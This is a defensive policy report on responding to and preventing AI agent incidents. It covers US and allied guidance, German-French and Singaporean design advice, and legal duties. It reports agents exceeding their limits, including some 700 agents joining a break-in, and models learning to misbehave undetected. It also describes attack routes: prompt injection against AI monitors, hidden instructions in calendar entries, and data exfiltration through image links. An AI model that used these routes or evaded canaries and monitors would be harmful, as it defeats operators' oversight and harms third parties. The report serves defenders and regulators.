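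The agencies recommend that laboratories use independent external auditors and evaluators. Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few little-known research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the laboratories do not hire established incident response firms. An incident response firm knows how to preserve a disk and trace a connection, but it may have little experience of working out why a model acted as it did, so a laboratory would probably need both kinds of organisation after a serious incident.

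### Detecting what the agent does

An organisation should define each agent's security boundary and permitted actions, then monitor the model, the harness (the software around the model), the host computer and the network. Monitoring should use real-time monitors and automated checks, and cover the agents' reasoning, outputs and actions.

The agencies suggest placing "canaries" in the environment to catch agents that exceed their limits. A canary is a decoy, such as a file or a password, that no legitimate task requires. The plumbing company could put a file named "salaries" in a folder that the booking agent should not be able to open, and set an alert for any access to it. Canaries largely avoid the rare-event problem that makes general monitors so expensive to run, because harmless actions hardly ever touch them. However, they detect only agents that touch a decoy, and would miss one that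 misuses the calendar it is allowed to change.

Organisations should also test their monitors by attacking them, and assume that a monitored model's outputs may contain exploits aimed at the monitor. If the monitor is itself a language model, the agent's text can be used for prompt injection against it. A simple program that counts cancellations doesn't have this weakness, so it makes sense to use one wherever a count is enough.

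METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that the laboratories rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson interprets the new practices as a specific warning against relying on AI systems alone, but he quotes a narrower recommendation, that organisations should use both people and AI systems to test their controls before deploying them. The agencies limit even this use of AI systems to cases where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. They ask for human judgement more directly at the next stage, when investigators establish the facts.

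### Shutting down and keeping the evidence

After an incident, the organisation should preserve the environment, the logs and, where the investigation needs them, the model weights and checkpoints (versions saved during training). According to National Law Review, the agencies also want it to keep rejected actions and tool calls. Without records of refused requests, an investigator could see an agent's one successful attempt at a forbidden action but miss the forty that failed before it.

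People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family than the one that caused the incident should cross-check them. An ordinary operator can arrange this cross-check by giving the logs to another developer's model, if the operator's contracts and privacy law allow it.

The agencies want affected agents to shut down automatically and similar agents to pause while investigators check whether they were involved. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop had warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, so a laboratory that stopped only the first one it noticed would have achieved very little.

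A shutdown policy should also cover failures of the controls, including monitors that stop working or that someone has tampered with. An agent may therefore have to stop even though it has done nothing wrong. The plumbing company can accept that if its monitor fails at night, because bookings can wait until morning. The operator of something like the patching agent needs to decide beforehand which steps the agent must finish before it stops.

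Stopping the agent may not remove what it left behind. The response therefore includes rebuilding compromised environments, closing hidden communication channels, removing backdoors in code and revoking every credential the agent accessed, not just its own keys. If the agent opened a folder of passwords, the organisation should change all of them, even if the logs don't show that the agent used any.

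### Restarting after an incident

Before restarting an agent, the organisation should rebuild it from verified copies of the weights, code and tool settings, and fix or report the flaws the agent exploited. It should then confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits, permission restrictions and shutdown mechanism all work. The agencies also want the organisation to document the decision to restart and the remaining risk it has accepted.

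The most useful test is to replay the incident against the strengthened controls. Because the model may act differently on a second run, an operator can submit the recorded actions to the new controls in a copy of the system. For example, if a booking agent cancelled forty visits, the company can check that the new limit stops the recorded sequence at the third cancellation. This shows that the controls would have caught that incident, but not that they would catch a variation of it.

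The agencies' advice on "training-safe recovery" is mainly for laboratories. Recovery from an incident during training should neither reinforce the behaviour that led to it nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect. If a laboratory penalises a model whenever the monitor detects a forbidden action, the model may learn to avoid the action or to perform it undetected. The alarms would stop in either case, so the laboratory could not tell from their absence which the model had learned. An operator that fine-tunes a model on its agent's past work has a simpler version of the problem and should leave the transcripts of the incident out of the training data.

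All this makes it safer to run the agent again, but it does not undo the harm. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examined public reports about recovery in 50 systems for running agents, 26 of them for programming. It graded functions such as resuming from a saved state, undoing changes and reading logs. Of 128 reports of real use, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure. Resuming from a saved state led to full recovery in one of 27 reports, and undoing changes did so in one of 15.

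These figures probably exaggerate how often recovery fails, because people are more likely to write about a lost project than about an undo button that worked. They are still a good reason to test recovery before relying on it. Hapuarachchi also found that none of the programming systems offered compensation, meaning a second action that offsets the outside effects of the first, such as cancelling an order the agent had placed. Experimental systems are meant to provide this, but the study found no reports of it working outside benchmarks. The plumbing company can restore its calendar from a copy, but somebody will have to phone the customers who have already received a cancellation.

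### Telling those affected, the government and the public

The organisation should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not its final target. For instance, if an agent went through a hosting company's server to reach another firm, the hosting company would need to know. The agencies also recommend sharing timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' responders, and sharing lessons with model developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers.

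NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, distinguishes formal notification of a designated authority from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. The practices cover both forms of reporting to government. Organisations should first meet any legal duty to report, though SC Media's *One report, many missions* notes that CISA is still finalising its main rule for critical infrastructure. They should then voluntarily tell the AI centres at NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses.

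The voluntary reports should concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised. Near-misses may be the most valuable part, because they reveal weak controls before anyone suffers a loss. They are also the easiest to keep quiet about, since no outsider knows they happened. A laboratory that reports thirty near-misses may look worse than a competitor that reports none, and a voluntary scheme does little to change that.

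The last practice is to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. The Vanguard USA's summary does not specify a number of days, so a laboratory could wait months and still claim to have followed the advice.

### When nobody yet knows the cause

Critics object that the definition of a control incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection or a backdoored model. In a footnote, NIST, NSA and CISA treat such actions as instructed, so these actions do not count as the primary cause of a control incident. A responder who finds forty cancelled visits may not know whether a customer's email contained an instruction to cancel them or the agent acted unprompted. A backdoor is even harder to recognise, because the trigger may look like ordinary text.

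Ariel Parnes of Mitiga made one version of this objection in TechRadar. His company sells security services and would benefit if companies took the gap seriously. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* also supports the objection, reporting that Gartner, a research and advisory company, finds no shared definition of an AI incident among its clients. Gartner analyst Craig Porter said that security chiefs struggle to categorise such events. Gartner also has a commercial interest, since it sells advice on this problem.

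The objection is correct about the definition, but it matters less in the first hours of a response, when responders don't need to know the cause. The organisation needs to know it later, to decide what to repair. After an injection, it should restrict whose text the agent reads. That would not help if the agent acted on its own, in which case the organisation should examine the task, the permissions and the model.

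The agencies' reply is that they wrote mainly for tests in which the laboratory controls most of what the agent reads, so the agent is less likely to meet a stranger's instruction there than in a company's inbox. Ordinary incident guidance already covers attacks. At the May workshop, Nelson (2026) explained in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that NIST's general guidance is written for every organisation's response team and covers cyber incidents, including those in which an AI system is the victim.

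The division between injections and control incidents is reasonable in principle, but it works less well when an agent gets onto the internet during a test and starts reading strangers' pages. It also gives a laboratory a reason to blame an injection whenever the evidence is unclear, because the event then no longer counts as a control incident. A sensible rule would treat every unexplained action as a possible control incident until investigators find an injected instruction in the logs.

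### Monitoring without identity

Parnes also objects that the monitoring practice lists the model, harness, host and network but omits identity, meaning the accounts and credentials an agent acts under. The Drift breach supports his objection, because the evidence was in Salesforce's record of the "Drift connection user". A laboratory's network log might show only an encrypted connection to an outside service, not which account the agent used.

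The rest of the document partly addresses his point. The agencies list credential management and zero trust among the established measures organisations should already have, and the response stage includes revoking credentials. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that the document refers to a NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens. The harness can also record which credential an agent uses when it calls an assigned tool.

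The gap is therefore in detection, and it is widest when an agent finds a credential that nobody assigned to it. The harness might record the command but not flag the account as one the agent should never have had. An alert on any login from an unexpected place or program would catch this more directly. Participants in NIST's workshop wanted stronger governance of the accounts that agents use, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The agencies could add identity as a fifth layer by adding one word. Until they do, an operator can add it to its own plan, since most mail and calendar services already keep login records.

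### The organisations that agents harmed

The most serious objection is that the practices address the organisations whose agents cause incidents, not those that suffer them. Hugging Face did not choose to take part in OpenAI's test. According to OpenAI's August incident report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A practice of notifying affected parties cannot help them until the laboratory knows it has something to report.

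NIST, NSA and CISA do address victims in the document. They recommend that laboratories create channels for outsiders to report incidents to them, and later share timelines and transcripts. The agencies could also reply that a break-in by an agent is an ordinary cyber incident for the victim, which has to close the flaw and change its passwords whether a person or an agent got in. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) already provides guidance for such incidents.

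That reply is mostly right about the technical work, but the victim still lacks some information that only the laboratory has, such as whether other agents kept copies of its data and whether the test is still running. The victim also has to guess which laboratory to ask, so a contact point shared by all the laboratories would work better than a separate channel at each. For now, an organisation that finds an unexplained intrusion should save its logs with exact times and network addresses, because a laboratory can compare those with its own test records.

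## Guidance from Germany, France and Singapore

The US practices mostly concern an agent that has already exceeded its limits. Two non-binding documents from outside the Five Eyes deal with an earlier stage, when a designer can still limit what a misled model can do. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the French national cyber agency, ANSSI, wrote one, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) wrote the other.

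### Titles, dates and versions

The German-French paper, *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, came out in August 2025 (LLM stands for large language model). A catalogue at the Universidad de los Andes gives its subtitle as "Foundation for Secure Agentic Systems". Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) credited the paper to BSI and the French data protection authority, CNIL, but ANSSI's short notice of the same title (2026) names ANSSI as BSI's co-author. The notice is dated 12 May 2026 but does not mention a revision, so the 2025 text is probably still current.

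CSA (2025) released a draft of its addendum on 22 October 2025 and took comments until the end of December. The current version is CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), dated 17 June 2026. CSA's web page still describes it as a consultation document, but Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA's Addendum on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) confirms that it is final and that its measures are voluntary. The addendum supplements two documents from 2024, guidelines with general principles and a companion guide with practical measures, so an operator needs all three.

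These agencies work closely with those of the Five Eyes. ANSSI co-signed an NCSC-UK paper on AI security in November 2023. Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany and Singapore later signed an ANSSI paper on managing AI risks, according to Digital Watch's *France’s ANSSI and international partners advocate risk-based approach for secure AI systems*.

### Zero trust applied to the model

Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI apply zero trust to systems built around a language model. Privacy Daily reports that they warn against blindly trusting such a system's outputs and automated actions. Other software therefore has to check the model's requests, as it would those of any other component.

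The Universidad de los Andes lists six principles: authentication and authorisation; input and output restrictions; sandboxing; monitoring, reporting and controlling; threat intelligence; and awareness. The plumbing company's booking agent can illustrate how each would apply to an agent with tools.

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that person or program may do. Suppose the company lets its plumbers ask the agent about their own visits. The software should pass the plumber's verified identity to the calendar service, which then returns only that plumber's visits. This keeps the agent from becoming a confused deputy. Telling the agent in its instructions to show only those visits is not authorisation, because the model may not follow them.

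Input restrictions limit what reaches the model. BSI covers them in a separate guide on evasion attacks, which manipulate a model's input to get past its safeguards. The guide is for developers and IT managers who run a pretrained model such as OpenAI's GPT, according to Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*. Attackers can hide instructions in invisible text, metadata or compressed archives, according to a blog post by the vendor ayedo, *BSI*. BSI's countermeasures include filters before and after the model, delimiters around outside text, and minimal privileges for the model's actions.

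BSI concedes that there is "no single bullet proof solution", according to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*. The article also mentions that Google's Gemini leaked data after processing a manipulated calendar entry. The plumbing company could easily overlook this route because a calendar looks like an internal source, even though strangers can often add entries by sending invitations.

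Output restrictions apply to everything the model produces, including text that looks harmless. If the agent's email replies can contain images from any website, an injected instruction could make the agent add an image whose web address includes a customer's phone number. When the recipient's mail program loads the image, it sends the number to the attacker's server. Ordinary software can prevent this by removing images and links that lead to sites not on an approved list.

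Sandboxing can isolate an agent's tasks from each other as well as from other systems. If each customer's conversation has its own memory, one customer's text cannot influence the next customer's booking. But the agent then forgets useful details, such as which customer has a dog. The company could let it save a few fixed fields ("dog: yes") but no free text.

Monitoring, reporting and controlling require someone who can act on what the monitor shows, for example by pausing the agent after its third cancellation in an hour. Threat intelligence means following new attacks and checking whether they would work against the company's own agent. After reading about the Gemini case, the company could send its agent a calendar invitation with a harmless hidden instruction. Awareness means that employees know how the agent can fail, including that its summary of an email may repeat an attacker's claims.

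A small firm should probably begin with authorisation, restrictions and sandboxing, because they keep working when nobody is monitoring them. It can leave much of the threat intelligence to its vendor if it asks what the vendor tests and how often.

### Following untrusted text to an action

CSA asks the system owner, usually the operator, to map the steps in an agent's workflow and follow untrusted data through them to the point where the agent acts. Programmers call this taint tracing. Data from an untrusted source, and anything derived from it, counts as tainted until a check shows that it is safe to use.

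Suppose a bank uses an agent to open accounts for small companies. Its map might look like this:

| Step | What the agent uses | What it produces | Can the applicant influence the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the application | Uploaded documents and a description of the business | Company name, registration number and owners | Yes, he supplied them |
| 2. Check the company register | The registration number | The official record | Only by choosing the number |
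| 3. Search the web | The names of the company and its owners | Articles and web pages | Yes, by publishing pages |
| 4. Write a summary | Everything so far | One page of text | Yes |
| 5. Rate the risk | The summary | "Low", "medium" or "high" | Yes |
| 6. Open the account | The rating | An account, if the rating is low | Yes, through the rating |

A fraudster writes in his business description that the bank's compliance department has already reviewed the company and found it low-risk. The model repeats this in the summary as a fact. It then reads the summary and outputs "low", and ordinary software opens the account. The output is tainted even though it is only one word, because the model chose it after reading the fraudster's text.

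The bank can use the map to decide where to interrupt this path. A filter at step 1 might miss the false claim because it is not worded as a command. It would be better to change step 5 so that ordinary software calculates the rating from facts in the official record, such as the company's age, and the model can only raise it. Tainted text could then make the bank more cautious but never less. Someone could still delay a competitor's application by publishing false accusations for the agent to find at step 3, but the bank can correct a delay more easily than a fraudulent account.

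The official record in step 2 is genuine, but the applicant chose which one the agent looked up, so a fraudster could enter the number of a respectable company he has nothing to do with. The bank therefore has to confirm that the applicant represents the company, for instance by sending a code to its registered address.

The bank might prefer to have an employee approve each account. She would then need to see the official record and the original application. The summary is tainted too, so if she read only that, the fraudster's claim would mislead her as it misled the model.

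Data can also leave the bank at step 3. If the agent can open web pages, an injected instruction could make it open an address on the fraudster's site that contains confidential details. To find such paths, the bank has to trace every way confidential data could leave, as well as every action that untrusted data could influence.

Tracing is less precise for agents than for ordinary programs because a model mixes everything it reads, whereas each value in a program has a definite origin. Once a model has read one stranger's email, all its later output in that task counts as tainted. If a single model does all the work, the map will mark almost every action as exposed, which is correct but gives the operator little idea where to start. The map is more informative when the designer separates the roles of reading and acting, and Debenedetti and colleagues' design does the tracing automatically.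 A workflow map needs only pen and paper, so the plumbing company could draw one before it buys an agent.

Many agents also choose their own steps, so there is no fixed workflow to draw, and the operator has to assume that text from any source can reach any action. With 5 tools that read outside text and 4 that can do harm, there are 20 combinations to consider. Adding one connector that does both, such as a second mail account, raises this to 6 × 5 = 30. The operator can reduce the number by removing tools, or by blocking harmful actions for the rest of a task once the agent has read outside text.

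### Whether a model may decide on access

ANSSI recommends limited access rights and human supervision of critical decisions. This advice and the warning against blind trust are hard to reconcile with letting a model grant access. The model can request a customer's file, but other software or a person has to decide whether to provide it. Taint tracing supports this, because any decision the model makes after reading a stranger's text is tainted.

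The Five Eyes agencies mostly agree. They want a central service to check each request, and they say an agent must never decide which actions need human approval. But they also suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. Under strict zero trust, each approval is another model output that needs checking, so agreement among several agents does not authorise the action.

The two positions are compatible if ordinary software first checks whether the user has the right to take an action, and agents can then refuse the action but cannot grant a right the user lacks. This would be less convenient, since the operator has to write down the users' rights beforehand, but it is the safer way to combine the two sets of advice.

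### Grading risk by what the agent can do

The Five Eyes agencies tell operators to classify actions by likelihood, impact and reversibility, but their central advice is to use agents for low-risk tasks, which requires rating whole tasks rather than individual actions. ANSSI also singles out critical decisions, and Digital Watch reports that ANSSI's risk-based paper calls for safeguards for critical AI applications. Operators who follow this advice still have to decide what "critical" means in their own business.

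A workflow map lets the operator make finer distinctions by grading each path from a source to an action. At the plumbing company, a stranger's email might lead to a draft reply, a new booking or the cancellation of another customer's visit. The draft does no harm if a person checks it, and the office can correct a wrong booking by phone, but a cancellation affects somebody who did not write the email. The company could allow new bookings without approval and require it for all cancellations, although the same agent handles both.

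This method would not have caught every failure. In the Australian gym case, nobody had fed the agent malicious text, so tracing untrusted data would have revealed nothing. A complete list of the agent's possible actions might still have helped, because an entry like "use any function on the gym's website" would have signalled a risk. Tracing would also have missed the Drift breach, which bypassed the agent's workflow. The German-French principle of authentication and authorisation is more relevant there, because it applies to every caller, whether or not a model is involved.

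### What evidence an operator should hold

ANSSI also recommends making the system's decision-making transparent. For an agent, a useful record would show which text the model read, which rule allowed the action and who approved it. This record would complement the logs, agent registries and attestation that the Five Eyes agencies recommend.

CSA's method also produces a document, the map, before the agent runs. An auditor can pick any path on the map and ask which check interrupts it. A buyer can ask a vendor for the map of a finished product, and should be wary if the vendor cannot draw one.

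The operator can also check the logs against the map. If a log shows the bank's agent calling a tool that is missing from the map, either someone has changed the agent without updating the map, or the agent has found a route that nobody considered. The operator needs to know in both cases. To keep the map current, the person who approves new tools could approve each one only after someone has drawn its paths.

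Neither the map nor a record of decisions shows where the model or its training data came from. ANSSI's older guide, *Security recommendations for a generative AI system*, covers only the architecture of such systems and leaves out data quality. For subjects outside the guide's scope, ANSSI refers readers to other bodies, including BSI and NIST, so a French operator may end up using American guidance for that part of its evidence.

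## How organisations, lawyers and regulators read the requirements

The law determines whether an operator has to keep such evidence, but commentary on the guidance can make the law easy to misjudge. In a MeriTalk article about the Five Eyes guidance of May 2026 on AI agents, Larry Kovalsky of the security company Netskope concludes that knowing what an agent can reach is now "a named federal security requirement".

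### Guidance or requirement

The text does not support him. ASD's ACSC and its partners list their practices under the heading "Recommended best practices" and say that the material is general and not legal advice. They cite no legal power to impose the practices, set no deadline and do not ask anyone to report on compliance. CISA announced the document on 1 May as "joint guidance". By contrast, when CISA (2026) announced an order on security updates less than six weeks later, it described the order as "requiring federal agencies" to act.

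The wording of individual practices may explain why the guidance is mistaken for law. Many practices begin with "require", "prohibit" or "ensure", as in the advice to require attestation from agents. Such wording describes what an operator should demand of its agents if it follows the guidance, but puts no legal duty on the operator.

Kovalsky has a better argument that a 2021 executive order and a 2022 memorandum on zero trust already oblige federal agencies to verify access continuously. If he is right, the duty would exist without the May guidance, but it would apply only to federal agencies and not to the plumbing company.

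### Logging in US federal agencies

Federal agencies do have binding rules on logs. In May 2026, the head of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, ordered them to change how they record activity on their systems (Vought, 2026). The memorandum, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (M-26-14), covers systems run by agencies or by companies on their behalf, but exempts national security systems and some defence and intelligence systems.

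OMB issued an earlier order in 2021, after several agencies lacked the logs they needed to investigate the SolarWinds intrusion, according to Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026). That order made agencies keep huge amounts of data, often without a clear use. The new order is less demanding and requires agencies to keep logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year.

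The deadlines run from the day CISA published a technical guide to the new rules. Edwards (2026), in *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture*, puts this on 20 August, which gives the following dates:

- 18 November 2026: each agency submits a logging plan
- 18 December 2026: its systems reach level 1 of a maturity scale that runs from 0 to 4
- 16 February 2027: level 2
- 6 July 2027: level 3

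The early levels allow large gaps in logging. At level 1, an agency's inventory must include 70% of a system's hardware and software, and the agency must collect logs from half of the inventoried items. It can therefore pass with logs from 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of the system. At level 3, both figures are 90%, so it can pass with logs from 81%. An agent could work on the remaining 19% without leaving any of the required logs.

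The memorandum is also inconsistent about how long logs must stay searchable. Its baseline requires six months, but level 3 requires only three months. Level 4 requires six months but has no deadline, so an agency could meet the deadline for every other level and still fall short of the baseline.

Vought mentions AI as a tool for attackers and defenders, but does not mention AI agents. His rules still apply to agents because they run on agencies' systems. The logs must show which identity performed an operation, what it changed or destroyed, and whether anyone's privileges changed. If the patching agent worked for a federal agency, these logs would show that its account had deleted the firewall records. The rules do not require the logs to include the insider's prompt, so the agency could comply and still be unable to explain the deletion.

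### Security updates

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the binding directive of 10 June, tells civilian federal agencies how quickly to repair known flaws in their software. The deadline for each flaw depends on four questions:

1. Can outsiders reach the affected system?
2. Does CISA list the flaw among those that attackers already use?
3. Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
4. Would the attack give total or only partial control?

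If an agency's calendar connector is open to the internet and has a listed flaw that lets attackers automate an attack and take total control, the agency has three days to repair it and must check for signs of intrusion. Less urgent flaws have longer deadlines, and some can wait until the next major upgrade. GovCIO Media's *CISA Overhauls Federal Cyber Risk Model With New Directive* explains that agencies had to start changing their policies immediately but had 180 days, until 7 December, before the repair deadlines applied.

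An agency can also change the answers by reducing its attack surface. If it takes the connector off the internet, the first answer becomes "no" and the agency may get more time under the directive.

The CISA directive does less about weaknesses specific to agents. The law firm Wiley points out in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that the directive does not address flaws that have no patch. Prompt injection is one such flaw, so an agency could install every update within three days and still run an agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email.

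### How the orders reach private companies

Neither order binds companies directly, but both can affect them through contracts. CISA told agencies to review their contracts and decide which need changes, according to *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* on Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington's blog. Security Boulevard's *Knowing What You Know* (2026) predicts that the logging rules will reach companies through service agreements, security reviews and the authorisations a system needs before an agency can use it.

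The clearest case so far is FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for US agencies. Six days after the directive, FedRAMP (2026) announced that certified providers would have to follow matching rules from 7 December 2026, instead of June 2027 as previously planned. A provider that misses the new date can keep its certificate until 7 March 2027 under a corrective plan, and every agency will be notified. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certificate.

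A vendor that sells an agent to both federal agencies and plumbers has a strong reason to patch quickly. The plumbers get the quick patches too, unless the vendor keeps a separate version for the government.

US defence law may eventually go further. Section 1513 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 orders the Department of Defense to write a security framework for the AI it acquires (Ferraro, *CMMC For AI?*, January 2026). The framework must cover data poisoning, tampering and accidental disclosure, and it extends to model weights and training data. This is the closest US measure to a binding rule on model provenance.

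For now, however, the duty falls on the department. Contractors will have to comply only once the department finishes the framework and writes it into its procurement rules and its certification scheme for suppliers. Ferraro expects the effect to spread beyond defence because the department buys so much. That is plausible for large AI developers, but less so for a small vendor that has never sold to the military.

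The next defence act might add a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the defence department. The House of Representatives passed a bill with this provision on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The provision was not yet law in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with a Senate committee's version. The provision concerns the military's own systems.

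### Two EU laws

The European Union regulates companies directly through its AI Act. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. They must resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance, and the article mentions poisoned training data, poisoned models and inputs designed to make a model err. Providers choose the security measures, which must suit the risk.

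The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring of individuals and safety components in the water supply. A booking agent for plumbers is not on the list. If the same company bought an agent to rank job applicants, the agent's provider would have to meet Article 15. The company, as the "deployer", would have lighter duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee the agent and keeping any logs it controls for at least six months.

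These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law postponed them less than a week before that date, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Until then, providers can use Article 15 to prepare.

The Cyber Resilience Act is broader in one respect, because it covers products with digital elements whether or not they use AI. An agent that a customer installs on its own computers would normally count as such a product, but one that runs entirely as an online service generally would not, unless it is the remote part of a product.

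The Act's requirements match the three concerns of the agencies' guidance rather well. Besides the software bill of materials, the Act requires manufacturers to protect programs and configuration against unauthorised changes and to limit the product's attack surface. Most of these requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, though, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, for example to take over installed agents, and must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of finding out.

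### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI covers similar subjects in 13 principles, from secure design to the disposal of old models and data. An organisation has to meet the code's main provisions only if it wants to claim that it follows the code, even though they use the word "shall", which lawyers normally associate with obligations.

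The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 came from the same work and is also voluntary. In their May guidance, the Five Eyes agencies list both texts among further resources but do not ask anyone to conform to them.

If the European Commission formally recognises a standard for a particular EU law, a product that meets the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. For the AI Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, rather than ETSI, to write the standards. Conforming to the ETSI standard is therefore useful evidence of good practice, but a vendor should not assume that it satisfies Article 15.

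A customer can also make the standard binding by contract. If a hospital's agreement with a vendor requires conformity with EN 304 223, the hospital can claim for breach when the vendor does not conform. The agreement could also require the vendor to "comply with" the May guidance, but that clause is likely to cause disputes because the document is full of recommendations. The hospital would do better to copy the ten or twelve practices it cares about into the contract.

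| Text | Who must comply | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance on agents | Nobody | No date |
| M-26-14 on logging | US federal agencies, with exceptions for national security | In stages, November 2026 to July 2027 |
| BOD 26-04 on updates | US civilian federal agencies | June 2026, repair deadlines from 7 December |
| FedRAMP's rules on flaws | Certified cloud providers | 7 December 2026 |
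| Section 1513 | US Department of Defense, later its contractors | For contractors, once the department has changed its rules |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly manufacturers | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| UK code and EN 304 223 | Nobody, unless a contract or law adopts them | No date |

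### Guidance as evidence of reasonable care

Non-binding guidance can still matter in court. In common-law countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, a company may have to pay for harm it could have prevented with reasonable care. In 1947, the US judge Learned Hand expressed this idea as a formula, under which reasonable care requires a precaution if its burden *B* is less than the probability of the harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*, or *B* < *P* × *L*.

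Suppose it costs the plumbing company $400 a year in staff time to approve every cancellation its agent proposes. Without this check, there is a 5% chance each year that the agent cancels an urgent visit and a leak does $20,000 of damage to a customer's kitchen. Then *P* × *L* is $1,000, which is more than the check costs, so leaving it out looks negligent. If the chance were 1%, *P* × *L* would be $200, and the company could defend leaving the check out.

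Courts rarely have such neat figures, and many do not use the formula at all. But the example shows how a customer's lawyer could use the May document to argue that the danger was foreseeable and that a cheap precaution was well known. The agencies' disclaimer would not prevent this, because it protects the agencies from claims and does not limit what a court may read.

The guidance would be evidence but would not settle the case. In many US states, breaking a safety statute can establish negligence by itself, but ignoring advice cannot. Following the advice is not a complete defence either. In 1932, Hand's court held the owners of two tugs liable for not having working radios, although most tug owners did not provide them. Courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so many disputes about agents will depend on the contract instead.

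### Where the law firms differ

Lawyers who have written about these texts disagree about how far this effect will go. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) is the most cautious, saying that the May guidance lacks the force of law but "may influence" what regulators expect. Mayer Brown suggests that companies consider the guidance when they negotiate contracts.

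National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release “Careful Adoption” Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and treats such guidance as a set of industry standards that "could establish duties of care". The summary at the top of the article makes a stronger claim than the body does, saying that the guidance "will shape" those duties.

Two other law firms make no claim about the guidance's legal effect. Reed Smith describes it as a list of good practices, and A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) summarises it for Australian clients.

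Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector* expects the logging rules in M-26-14 to become "a benchmark or de facto standard of care" for private companies, although they bind only the government. Wiley calls the shortest deadlines in the directive on updates "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and fears that people will mistake them for a schedule that every organisation should follow.

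The prediction about logs seems the most likely to come true. A court or regulator can easily check a company's records against a figure such as six months, and there has been little other official advice on how long to keep them. The May guidance contains nothing as specific. For example, it does not define a low-risk task. To use it, a judge would first have to decide which of its more than a hundred practices a reasonable company would have adopted.

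All of these are forecasts by firms that advise clients on the same subject. Two examples from regulators, neither concerning agents, give some support to the idea that good practice can become a duty. According to Mondaq, New York's financial regulator already requires some of the largest companies it supervises to use centralised logging. The National Law Review article cites earlier US enforcement actions, including a 2024 order, that stressed risk assessments and vendor oversight.

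Australia offers a closer precedent. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* compares the May guidance to the Essential Eight, a short list of security measures from Australia's cyber agency, and expects public and private organisations to adopt the guidance. The Essential Eight began as advice, but the Australian government has required its own departments to implement it since 2022. The comparison is too favourable to the May guidance, however, because a list of eight measures is much easier to turn into a rule. Forrester, a research company, also has a commercial interest, since it promotes its own framework of 39 controls as the way to apply the guidance. It turns some of the agencies' recommendations into mandatory steps.

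### Auditors and insurers

Auditors need something definite to check. They can check whether an organisation follows the agencies' advice to compare its registry of agents with those actually running by asking for the date and result of the last comparison. The advice to build "AI literacy" is too vague to audit, since almost any training course would satisfy it. If auditors adopt the guidance as a checklist, they will probably favour practices that produce documents, which are not always those that prevent the most harm.

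Insurers can make guidance binding in practice by asking on application forms whether a company follows it. In 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel a cyber policy because a customer, International Control Services, had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, a login that needs more than a password. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy, so the company lost its cover even though no law had required it to use such logins everywhere.

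An insurer could ask in the same way whether a person approves every payment an agent makes. The plumbing company should check the agent's settings before answering. If it says "yes" without checking and is wrong, it could lose its cover when it makes a claim, whereas answering "no" truthfully might only raise its premium.

### What surveys show about compliance

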